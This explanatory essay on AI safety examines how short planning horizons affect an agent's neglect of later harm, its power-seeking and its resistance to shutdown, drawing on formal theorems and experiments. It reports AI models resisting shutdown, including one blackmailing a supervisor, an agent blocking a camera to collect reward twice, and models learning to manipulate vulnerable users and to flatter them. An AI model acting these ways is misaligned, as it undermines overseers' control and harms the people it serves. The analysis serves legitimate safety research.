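An agent that cleans up after itself may not care about what comes later. Suppose that restoring a deleted folder would prevent a later loss of 100 points. If the agent gives up no points to restore it, even a short-horizon agent may do so, so its choice shows little. If the agent gives up 1 point to restore the folder but refuses to give up 5, it seems to care a little about the later loss, giving it between 1 and 5 percent of its full weight. But the agent may also have a reason to clean up before the deadline, such as an inspection at 5 p.m. It is therefore worth raising the number of points the agent must give up and, in a separate test, removing the inspection.

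An agent that deletes the backups because it mistakes them for old log files needs better information, and a penalty on lost backups would not help it recognize them. But neglect causes some mistakes. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an unfamiliar folder holds something worth 100 points, and looking inside would show whether it does. Looking is worth up to 10 points to an agent that counts the loss. It is worth nothing to a short-horizon agent if the loss would come to light only after the deadline, so that agent won't spend even a minute on it and deletes the backups without knowing what they are. An overseer can test whether neglect caused the mistake by seeing if the agent checks more carefully when errors come to light before the 5 p.m. deadline.

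Hurrying is harder to classify because the firm sometimes wants it. Suppose the manager says that each minute without a website costs the firm $1,000, so a ten-minute test costs $10,000. The agent should skip the test if it would prevent an expected loss of $2,000, but run it if it would prevent an expected loss of $50,000. A short-horizon agent skips it in both cases if the loss falls after the deadline. To detect a short horizon, the overseer should therefore keep the urgency the same and vary the size of the later loss.

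*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studies agents that cannot finish their task without breaking a rule. In one scenario, the rules forbid flying, but the user's deadline requires it. The agent should refuse and explain why. Under such pressure, agents tended to give up safety to complete the task, and models with stronger reasoning did so more readily, constructing justifications for it. An agent can do this without having a short horizon. Booking the flight breaks the rule immediately, so the agent may be giving too much weight to finishing the task and too little to the rule.

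### Telling neglect from error

An overseer can change one thing about the task and see whether the agent's choice changes. Three changes are useful:

| Cause of the damage | Move the deadline past the damage | Tell the agent about the later cost | Charge for the cost before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | The agent avoids the damage | No change | Any charge is enough |
| Offloading | The agent stops if the later cost is larger than its gain | No change | The charge must exceed the gain |
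| Gambling | The agent stops if the expected loss is larger than its gain | No change | The expected charge must exceed the gain, and the agent must be able to pay it |
| Error | No change | The agent avoids the damage | No change until the agent learns what causes the charge |

These predictions apply to a single choice. If the overseer repeats the charge many times during training, a mistaken agent can learn what to avoid, and neglect and error become harder to tell apart.

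Moving the deadline should not give the agent more time to work. The website should be due at 5 p.m. in both versions, but the overseer should score the server at 5 p.m. in one and on Friday in the other. Otherwise, an agent may spare the backups only because it had time to copy them. The overseer also needs to run each version many times, since an agent that ignores a cost may choose the harmless option half the time by chance.

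Telling a language model about a later cost can also change what it infers the user wants. "The firm will need these backups next month" sounds like a request to keep them, and a model that otherwise gives no weight to next month might keep them just to follow the request. The overseer can reduce this problem by first asking the model to predict what would happen if someone deleted the backups, without saying which answer they hope for. If the model predicts the loss correctly and then deletes the backups anyway, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason.

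*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing the effect of a warning. It gave models a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same job, and explicitly described the harm the second would do. The safe tool kept returning errors while the models faced time limits, scarce resources and other pressures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79 percent on the benchmark's measure of how strongly a model tends to choose the harmful tool. Since the models had been told about the harm, lack of information can't fully explain such choices.

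But a model may not use a warning it is given. When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names and left the warnings unchanged, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. The model had apparently relied partly on the names to recognize danger. The safe tool was also not an easy alternative, because it kept failing. The researchers did not vary whether the harm fell before or after a deadline, so the experiment cannot show whether a short horizon caused any of these choices. To test that, they would have to keep the warnings, tools and working time the same and change only the date at which the harm stops counting.

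## How a short horizon weakens the incentive to gain power

The website agent puts no value on the backups it leaves behind at 5 p.m. or on any passwords, money or computers it still holds then. Its indifference to keeping those resources is why some safety researchers propose short horizons as a precaution. They reason that gaining power usually takes effort or resources now and brings benefits later, and that benefits after the deadline don't count toward the agent's objective. An agent with a near deadline therefore has no reason to pursue power that takes a long time to build.

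### An investment that pays off too late

Suppose an agent can spend 20 points to gain control of more computers. Setting them up takes 6 steps, and from step 7 onward they bring in 5 points a step. The agent needs 4 steps of income to earn back the 20 points, so it gains points overall only if its horizon is longer than 10 steps.

| Deadline | Income before the deadline | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
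| Step 6 | 0 | −20 |
| Step 8 | 10 | −10 |
| Step 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Step 12 | 30 | +10 |
| Step 50 | 220 | +200 |

In general, the horizon has to exceed the time it takes to build the power plus the cost divided by the income per step.

An agent with a deadline at step 6 would refuse to buy the computers even if they brought in a million points a step, just as it ignores damage after the deadline, however large. Discounting gives weaker protection. An agent with no deadline and a discount factor of 0.5 refuses the computers at 5 points a step but buys them if they bring in more than 1,280 points a step. A steep discount can therefore fail when the payoff is very large, which is the case safety researchers worry about most.

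The incentive to gain power also weakens toward the end of a run. An agent with a deadline at step 100 has good reason to buy the computers at the start, but with only ten steps left, it has too little time to use them for the purchase to be worthwhile. The agent also has the least reason to look after the server at the end of the run.

### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, offer a mathematical account of why agents with many different goals might seek power. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible goals:

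power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Neither figure depends on the discount factor.

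Turner and colleagues prove that under certain symmetry conditions, actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. Here "tend" means that if any reward function's rewards are rearranged among the states in every possible way, the action that keeps more options open is strictly better in at least as many arrangements as the action that keeps fewer open.

This result holds at every discount factor, but a short horizon can still make a difference, as a small example shows. An agent chooses between two corridors. The left one leads to a single room and the right one to a choice of two rooms, and the agent stays in whichever room it enters. Every corridor and room has a random reward between 0 and 1, which the agent knows in advance and receives for each step it spends there.

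| Steps that count, including one in the corridor | Chance that the right corridor is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 10 | 67% |

If only one step counts, the agent picks the corridor with the higher reward and the extra room is irrelevant. Turner and colleagues make the same point about a discount factor of 0. But with only two steps, most of the preference for the right corridor returns, because the agent gives up nothing to get the extra option and can use it almost at once. A short horizon removes the incentive to gain power that is slow to become useful or requires a large sacrifice, and the theorem on options doesn't cover either case.

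Turner and colleagues' results on shutdown apply to agents with the longest possible horizon, which maximize their average reward over an endless run. They prove that such agents tend to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is shut down can never reach any other state. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favor survival, even though few resemble the game's score.

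Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but have not proved, that agents with a discount factor near 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of others. The theorems are consistent with the idea that long horizons encourage power-seeking, but they do not show how fast the incentive fades as the horizon shrinks.

An agent's preference for keeping its options open can also prevent damage. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it reduces what the robot can do later. If the horizon is short enough to remove this preference, the robot no longer has that reason to leave the vase intact.

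### Patience and the shutdown button

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and does not try to prevent or cause the pressing. By Thornley's Third Theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether someone presses the button later, which is one particular use of power.

The proof compares possible lives of the agent, each written as a list of how many points it gets at each step. In the life (10, 10), the agent gets 10 points at each of two steps. In the life (10, shutdown), someone presses the button before the second step. Suppose the agent is patient enough to have two preferences:

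- It prefers (6, 18) to (10, 10), so it would give up 4 points now to get 8 more later.
- It prefers (10, 10) to (14, 2), so it would not take 4 more points now and lose 8 later.

If the agent prefers (10, 10) to (10, shutdown), it must also prefer (6, 18) to (10, shutdown), so it would give up 4 points at the first step to prevent the shutdown. If it prefers (10, shutdown) to (10, 10), it must also prefer (10, shutdown) to (14, 2), so it would give up 4 points at the first step to cause the shutdown. If it is indifferent between (10, 10) and (10, shutdown), both conclusions follow.

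A more patient agent might give up 7 points now to get 8 later. The same reasoning shows that it would give up 7 points to influence the button. An agent that cares only about the present step would not give up even 1 point, so the first step of the proof fails.

The theorem assumes that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them, that its rankings are consistent with one another, and that its ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available. It also assumes that the agent cares only about when the shutdown happens and how many points it gets at each step.

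Thornley illustrates the result with an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, the agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. If it treats a shutdown like a step with no discoveries, it will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and find the 101. It could put everything it would have used to find the 50 facts into resisting shutdown.

Thornley considers training impatient agents a promising approach but warns that impatience makes them less useful. Each action starts a new step, so an agent with no patience would consider only the immediate result of each action. Thornley expects such an agent to appear to flail. A developer who wants useful work has to allow some patience, and must then make sure that the agent always loses more by interfering with the button than it is willing to give up. If the agent loses nothing by interfering, even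 a slight preference for staying on may be enough to make it interfere.

### A planning limit that moves with the agent

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes an agent that runs indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. At each step, the agent builds a model of a world that ends after N steps, finds the best action in that model, and takes that action in the real world.

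Holtman claims that giving an agent a horizon of N steps has three benefits. The agent never starts a plan that pays off only after N steps, so people can more easily predict what it will do. Mistakes in its reward function about the far future have no immediate effect on safety. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short horizon. For example, if N is 8, the agent would not prepare against a shutdown due in nine steps.

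With N = 8, buying the computers always looks like a loss of 10 points, so the agent never buys them, even if it runs for years. An agent with a fixed deadline years away would buy them on the first day.

Holtman's agent also has no last step at which it could wreck the server without consequence, because its eight-step horizon moves forward with each step, as the search limit of a chess program does. Suppose a leak will do 10 points of damage in nine steps, and fixing it at any time before then loses the agent 1 point. The agent ignores the leak now but repairs it at the next step, when the damage falls within the horizon. The moving horizon does not help with a deleted folder that nobody can restore, because by the time the loss falls within the horizon, it is too late to prevent it.

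Besides the short horizon, Holtman's paper includes designs for an emergency stop button and an automatic stop after a set time. Holtman argues that no single mechanism can bring the risk to zero, so a powerful agent needs several.

### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) use a physical barrier so that an agent could benefit from outside power only after the deadline. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. No information leaves the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

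BoMAI chooses actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode. If it persuaded the operator to go out and buy it a thousand computers, the rewards for that episode would be fixed before the operator reached the shop, so the computers could not add to them. BoMAI may still seek power inside the room, such as influence over how the operator scores its answers.

The agent must also believe that outside power is useless. Its rewards are stored in the computer's memory, and it might suppose that the stored number is what counts, even if someone changes it later. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits this belief and the correct one equally well.

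To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favor models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells cut the starting weight to about a thousandth. A model that tracks both the room and the outside world should need more memory than one that tracks only the room.

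If the memory assumption holds, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over in some episodes. Their evidence for the memory assumption is that the better agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This evidence is only loosely related to a model of an operator, a room and everything outside it.

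The word "asymptotically" in the title means that the guarantee applies only in the long run. Based on an informal argument, Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that opening the door brings no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run, but *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), an extended version of the work, expresses the hope that it will inform practical designs.

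BoMAI's indifference to the outside world also causes problems. It is rewarded for a convincing answer, whether or not the answer is right. If it proposes a faulty bridge design, the bridge collapses long after the episode, too late to affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the operators start another episode and ask for the best argument that the proposal will fail, so that the operators become better judges over time.

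BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterward. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This defense works against an open threat, but not if the operator mistakes a harmful plan for a good one and carries it out.

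### Power that comes quickly

The case for short horizons depends on power being slow to build. If a more capable agent can set up the computers in 1 step by giving up 5 points, doing so raises its total score whenever its horizon exceeds 2 steps. The same deadline therefore gives less protection as agents improve. A day is a short time for a person to gain influence over a company, but software can send thousands of messages in that time.

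An agent can gain some kinds of power with a single message. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 4 in a fictional company. The model could infer from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad also describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still answered later problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. The later problems were part of the same task, so a deadline at the end of the task would not have removed the reason to avoid shutdown.

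Part of this behavior may have come from unclear instructions. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, though it was still 72 percent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the prompt explained how to let the shutdown happen. The original experiment shows that a model can resist shutdown during a short task, but it is weak evidence that staying on was the models' goal.

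*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But the claim may be of little use for predicting an agent's behavior, because it is often impossible to rank the agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If such an agent could gain that power within hours, a one-day deadline would do little to discourage it.

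Developers can respond by shortening the horizon further, which makes the agent less useful, or by making power slower to get. If a company takes a week to approve requests for new computers, an agent with a one-day horizon has no reason to ask. The sealed room is the extreme case, since the agent cannot gain power outside it before the episode ends. For a deadline to work, developers need to know how quickly the agent could gain power by any route, including routes they did not intend to provide.

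### A series of short-lived agents

Another objection is that a series of short-horizon agents might behave like a single agent with a long horizon. A company may run a new copy of the agent every day, each with a horizon of one day, but the company wants its profits to keep growing for years.

Suppose each copy's score is the money it makes that day. Each copy can spend $20 on a deal that will bring the next day's copy $50. If no copy spends, none makes anything from these deals. If they all spend, every copy after the first makes $30, because it receives $50 and spends $20. The copies therefore seem to have a reason to cooperate.

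The usual reply is that today's copy is $20 better off if it keeps its money, whether or not it has received the $50, and that tomorrow's copy cannot pay it back.

People who expect cooperation answer that training might still produce it. Suppose developers try out two policies for 100 days each and keep the one with the higher average daily profit. Always spending averages $29.50 and never spending averages zero, so the developers will keep the first policy, even though they measured only daily profits. But if training compares spending the $20 with keeping it on a single day, with the same payoff carried over from the day before, it will favor keeping it.

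The disagreement therefore depends largely on what the training process compares. Krueger and colleagues saw both outcomes in their game, where an agent can give points to the next day's agent, and the training method partly determined which one occurred. An agent might also cooperate, whatever its training rewarded, because it believes that its copies will all choose as it does.

A company could prevent some of this by using a different agent each day, because today's agent would then have less reason to expect the next one to follow the same plan. But the company would lose the profits that cooperation brings, so it has a commercial reason not to switch agents.

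Power can also build up without any cooperation between agents. Suppose each day's agent needs access to one more company system to do its job. It has no reason to give up that access at the end of the day, because doing so takes effort and the agent ignores risks that fall after its deadline. After 100 days, the latest agent may have access to 100 systems, although no agent planned this. The company can prevent the build-up by cancelling all access every night.

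An agent might start another program to help it and leave that program running. Unless that program has its own deadline, it may keep gathering resources after the agent has finished.

### Doubts about the shutdown theorems

Thorstad questions how much the mathematical results show about real agents. Among them is Thornley's First Theorem, under which an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed when it loses nothing by doing so. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks it to.

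A request to shut down could change the agent's choice because it is evidence that staying on might cause serious harm. The agent may also care about respecting people's wishes. Thorstad argues that Thornley's result supports fears of catastrophe only if agents are largely indifferent to such wishes or badly mistaken about them, which would need a separate argument.

Thorstad does not dispute the Third Theorem, but a similar point applies to it. Suppose an agent can block the button and get (6, 18), or leave it alone and get (10, shutdown). If ignoring a request counts as a loss of 15 points at the second step, blocking the button gives (6, 3). That total of 9 is less than the 10 points from accepting shutdown, so even a perfectly patient agent that counts shutdown as zero would leave the button alone.

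Thornley doubts that developers can rely on such an aversion. An agent trained not to block the button may still talk people out of pressing it. The aversion may also be strong enough in training but too weak when the agent later finds an unusually large opportunity. A patient agent would give up more to find a way to interfere that its training did not cover.

Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar about agents in situations unlike their training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For each such function that favors shutdown in the new situation, swapping two rewards gives another that favors staying on. But the swap has this effect only if the agent discounts the future very little, so the theorem does not cover agents with short horizons.

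Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Similarly, a model trained to honor shutdown requests may honor them in unfamiliar settings.

A companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), applies a similar criticism to Turner and colleagues. In its example, developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem on options implies that most reward functions favor entering it.

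If that conclusion is right, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of available states is a poor guide to what it will do. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the second view, and adds that we can learn little about an agent from a fact about most rearrangements of its rewards, because it acts on the rewards it actually has.

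The computer example does not depend on these theorems. If the extra 5 points per step serve an agent's goal, a longer horizon gives it more reason to get them. Thorstad's criticism concerns how many agents would pursue such gains against people's wishes. If few would, a short horizon prevents less harm than its supporters expect, and this benefit is less likely to outweigh the damage a short horizon may cause after the deadline.

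### Indifference to the length of life

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a way to make agents accept shutdown without making them impatient. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent can prefer one 100-step life to another, but it has no preference between a 5-step life and a 100-step life.

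Suppose an agent works to increase a user's bank balance. It always chooses a 100-step life that earns $1,001 over a 100-step life that earns $1,000. But it chooses at random between either of these and a 5-step life that earns $10, and it would still do so if the longer life earned $1 million. An agent that was exactly indifferent between the shorter and longer lives would switch to the longer one if that life earned even a dollar more.

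This breaks the chain of preferences in the Third Theorem. The agent has no preference between (10, 10) and (10, shutdown), because the lives differ in length. It still has no preference if the second step of the longer life is worth 18 points, so it has no reason to give up 4 points to prevent the shutdown. But it may give up 4 points now for 8 later if both lives are equally long.

Thornley shows that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts roughly as if it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. Thornley also argues that developers can train for POST more easily than for a general aversion to resisting shutdown, which depends on complicated human preferences. The training gives the agent less reward if it keeps choosing lives of the same length, and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before, so its best policy is to choose at random.

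Thorstad describes a test of this method by Cullen and colleagues (2026), in which agents collected coins on a small grid and could extend the game by pressing a button. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both randomness and usefulness. But the usefulness score compared each agent only with the best result for a game of the same length. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that chooses each half the time collects about 50 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for safety.

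POST also leaves an agent with other reasons to gain power. An agent that expects to run for 100 steps, and treats that as beyond its control, still has good reason to buy the computers that bring in 5 points a step from step 7. It would not spend resources to protect them from a shutdown, but it might use them for anything else that serves its goal. A short horizon discourages slow investments of every kind, while POST is meant only to stop the agent from trying to influence its own shutdown.

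POST also does not determine how the agent treats what happens after shutdown. Suppose two lives both last 100 steps and differ only in whether the firm's backups survive. POST allows the agent to prefer the life in which they survive, but does not require it to. If the agent counts only what happens up to step 100, it will neglect the backups just as a short-horizon agent would. Developers can prevent this by including the backups in the terminal value.

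Concern for the world after shutdown can also restore an agent's reason to seek lasting power. One of Thornley's examples is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it also counts paperclips made after its shutdown, it has a reason to leave behind a factory or another AI system that keeps making them. People could switch off the agent without resistance and still have to deal with what it left behind.

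## Whether a shorter horizon always means less harm

People who propose short horizons accept some neglect in exchange for less power-seeking. This tradeoff is harder to judge because total harm doesn't always fall as the horizon shrinks.

An aligned agent, meaning one whose goals match what people want, gives proper weight to next year and the next century if it has a long horizon. Some AI safety researchers argue that shortening its horizon increases the harm at first, because the agent will pursue prosperity now by using up resources that people need later. The trend reverses once the horizon is too short for the agent to do much damage, and how short that is depends on its abilities. A weak agent may be harmless with a horizon of a day, while a very capable one could do great damage within hours, and even a horizon of a few seconds might not make it safe.

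Others expect a fixed window to limit the damage. Suppose an agent's only goal is to have as much money as possible in a bank account this time tomorrow. It might steal or deceive people today, but it has little reason to protect itself from a shutdown next week. A fixed window can also prevent endless checking. An agent that has to make a million paperclips, with no deadline, might keep gathering computers to become more certain that it counted correctly. If only today's count matters, it has no reason to keep checking tomorrow.

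The time limit has to apply to all of the agent's goals. If designers tell the agent to earn money for a day and then maximize its chance of staying switched off, the second goal has no deadline. The surest way to stay off might be to get rid of everyone who could switch it back on.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. Whether a long horizon is an advantage or a danger depends on whether the agent's goals are good or bad. The effect of a shorter horizon also depends on how long the agent takes to benefit from gaining power and how soon the damage from neglect outweighs its gain.

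### Two thresholds

The agent that can buy extra computers gains from doing so only if its horizon exceeds 10 steps. Suppose it can also take a harmful shortcut that gains 6 points at the first step and loses 1 point at every later step. An agent with a horizon of T steps counts T − 1 of those losses, so the shortcut is worth 7 − T points to it. It takes the shortcut only if T is below 7.

If the agent acts only when it would gain, horizons from 7 to 10 steps avoid both harms. It would break even on the shortcut at 7 steps and on the computers at 10. But if the shortcut gains 12 points, the agent takes it at any horizon below 13 steps. Horizons of 11 and 12 steps then lead to both harms, and no horizon avoids both.

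Suppose the shortcut's costs continue through step 100, and an agent with the extra computers goes on to do 1,000 points of harm. The table shows the total harm to everyone else, after subtracting what the shortcut gains.

| Agent's horizon | Harm if the shortcut gains 6 | Harm if the shortcut gains 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 93 | 87 |
| 9 steps | 0 | 87 |
| 12 steps | 1,000 | 1,087 |
| 20 steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |

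With the larger gain, cutting the horizon from 20 steps to 12 adds harm, and cutting it further to 9 removes most of the harm. With the smaller gain, a horizon of 9 steps is harmless, but at 5 steps the agent takes the shortcut again. If the agent is aligned and would do no harm with its computers, the table no longer includes the 1,000 points, and a shorter horizon never helps.

In general, the agent takes the shortcut if its horizon is below 1 plus the gain divided by the damage per step. A safe range exists only if the damage cancels the gain before the computers would become profitable. A more capable agent can therefore eliminate this range. If it can set up the computers fast enough to profit at any horizon above 2 steps, every horizon leads to at least one of the harms, even with the smaller gain, and horizons of 3 to 6 steps lead to both.

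Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, found a safe middle range of horizons in a small simulated task, where an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. When the guidance was unreliable, an agent with too short a horizon failed, one with a longer horizon completed the task, and one with a still longer horizon blocked the camera to collect the reward twice.

The two-threshold model is much simpler than any real job. A working agent meets many shortcuts and many routes to power, each with its own threshold, so a horizon that avoids one pair of harms may allow another. Designers also can't set a trained model's horizon to exactly 9 steps, and they may not know what its horizon is.

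The model also assumes that the agent's own reward falls when the damage arrives. If a firm's losses never affect the agent's score, the agent will ignore them however long its horizon is.

Finally, the model leaves out chance. Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider an agent that stops when its budget runs out, and estimate how far a designer must lengthen its horizon before a cautious action becomes the best one. The number of extra steps is roughly proportional to the agent's expected earnings divided by how much caution improves its chance of survival. If caution improves that chance by 1 percentage point instead of 10, the horizon has to grow about ten times as much. The designer may be unable to do this, since planning further ahead takes more computation.

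### Influence over people

An agent can also raise its reward by changing the preferences of the people who reward it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that can do this to their users. They count a change as influence if it would not have happened had the system done nothing. Some earlier researchers recommended short horizons to prevent such influence, while others recommended longer ones. Carroll and colleagues show that either can be right, depending on the kind of influence.

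In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100, but it makes him a believer, and each later one scores +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so the system has an incentive to convert Bob only if its horizon is longer than two steps. Some kinds of influence also take several steps, and a system trained with a shorter horizon than that cannot learn them.

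Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with a finite number of states, no chance events, and one possible, permanent change of preferences. If the average reward per step after the change can be higher than the best average without it, then every optimal plan with a long enough horizon includes the change. A long horizon gives the higher average enough steps to outweigh any reward lost in making the change.

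With clickbait, a shorter horizon can cause more harm. A misleading headline gets more clicks now, but the disappointed user responds less to later recommendations. A system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait because it does not count the later loss. If it looks at least two steps ahead and replans at each step, it chooses real news every time. But if it has a fixed deadline two steps away, its best plan is to show real news first and clickbait at the last step, because it does not count losses after the deadline.

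A third kind of influence earns more than leaving the user alone, but only at middle horizons. In one example, leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing the user loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 at the third and 1 point less at each step after that.

| Horizon | Total if the system leaves the user alone | Total if it influences the user |
|---|---|---|
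| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

Cutting the horizon from 20 steps to 10 creates an incentive for influence, and cutting it further to 4 removes that incentive. Carroll and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which influence is the best plan exactly when the horizon is an odd number of steps.

A real system can influence people in several ways at once. YouTube lengthened the horizon of its recommendations partly to discourage clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. They warn that a longer horizon could also let a recommender discover that addicted users watch more, though they leave open whether current systems have done so. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of platforms' measures of "long-term value", which mostly track whether users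 stay and keep using the service. Pursuing these measures can worsen addiction and echo chambers.

A recommender's horizon can also be hard to determine. In 2016 YouTube's system chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. It looked myopic because it made one choice at a time. But engineers retrain such a system's predictions on the behavior its own choices produce. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session. The system's effective horizon is then the length of a session.

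Language models can influence people for an immediate reward too. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A short horizon does not remove the incentive to manipulate if the user's approval follows immediately.

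OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a milder case from April 2025. An update made GPT-4o flattering and insincerely supportive, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. The company concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Part of its remedy was to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That should reduce the reward for flattery that users come to regret, but it also rewards any influence that keeps users satisfied for longer.

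### Outcomes to pursue and outcomes to avoid

A designer might hope to keep the agent's goals short-term and still prevent lasting damage. Carlsmith separates long-term outcomes that people want an AI system to pursue, such as maximum profit next year, from those they want it to avoid, such as poisoned drinking water in a century. Many tasks involve no long-term outcome to pursue, but almost all carry the unstated condition that the agent should not cause serious harm later.

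Developers already try to train this condition into their models. If a user asks for help building a bomb, the model should refuse even if the bomb will not go off for ten years. The training may consist of short conversations, but developers want models to avoid causing harm long after those conversations end. Carlsmith worries that such training pushes models toward goals that outlast the episode, which could lead to scheming, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later. Training models not to neglect later harm could therefore restore the motive for power-seeking that a short horizon was meant to remove.

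The danger depends on whether the model learns a rule about its own actions or a lasting goal, and both could lead to the same behavior in training. An agent can follow the rule "Don't delete a firm's only backups" without caring about anything after its deadline. The goal "Make sure the firm always has backups" gives the agent a reason to keep its access to the server and to resist anyone who might replace it.

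Carlsmith also points out that some outcomes are narrower targets than others. Far more possible futures have safe drinking water next year than have a particular company earning a billion dollars. An agent can usually avoid poisoning the water by leaving it alone, so the requirement not to poison it gives the agent little reason to seek power. An agent that wanted to protect the water from everyone else would have much more reason to seek power.

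Carlsmith responds to the worry by arguing that people can often supply the foresight themselves. A model with short-term goals can look for bugs, run brief experiments and test security, while people consider the later effects of its proposals. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to earn a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year but can't work out how. An AI system suggests one step at a time and aims only for the reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognize good steps, the system's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the money, even though it has no long-term goal of its own.

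Having a person check each command works only as well as that person's judgment. The manager can save the backups this way only if they notice, before the agent runs the command, that the folder holds the sole copy. A manager who faces thousands of commands an hour will miss some. Carlsmith adds that if the system can persuade people to reward plans that don't work, it will likely produce plans that look good and fail, rather than plans designed to take over. Those failures still harm the person, but less than a takeover would.

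Carlsmith takes several other doubts seriously. Some safety work may be too hard for people even to check, and developers may be unable to produce a model with only short-term goals. Someone could turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one fairly easily, or get better results by training for long-term goals directly. In the full report, Carlsmith says that training on shorter tasks may reduce the risk of scheming, but that a model seeking only its reward for the current episode might still try to take over if the episode is long.

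### Weighing the two harms

Suppose a short horizon does replace power-seeking with neglect. One case of neglect usually does limited damage, as when a firm has to spend a week rebuilding its records. An agent that gained lasting control over important systems could do far more harm. But neglect can happen on any ordinary job, while a disaster caused by power-seeking might be extremely rare.

Suppose neglect costs $50 per run on average, and a short horizon removes a one-in-a-billion chance per run of such a disaster. The short horizon is then worthwhile on average if the disaster would cost more than $50 billion. If the chance is ten times smaller, the disaster would have to cost more than $500 billion. These figures are invented, and there is no reliable estimate of the real chance.

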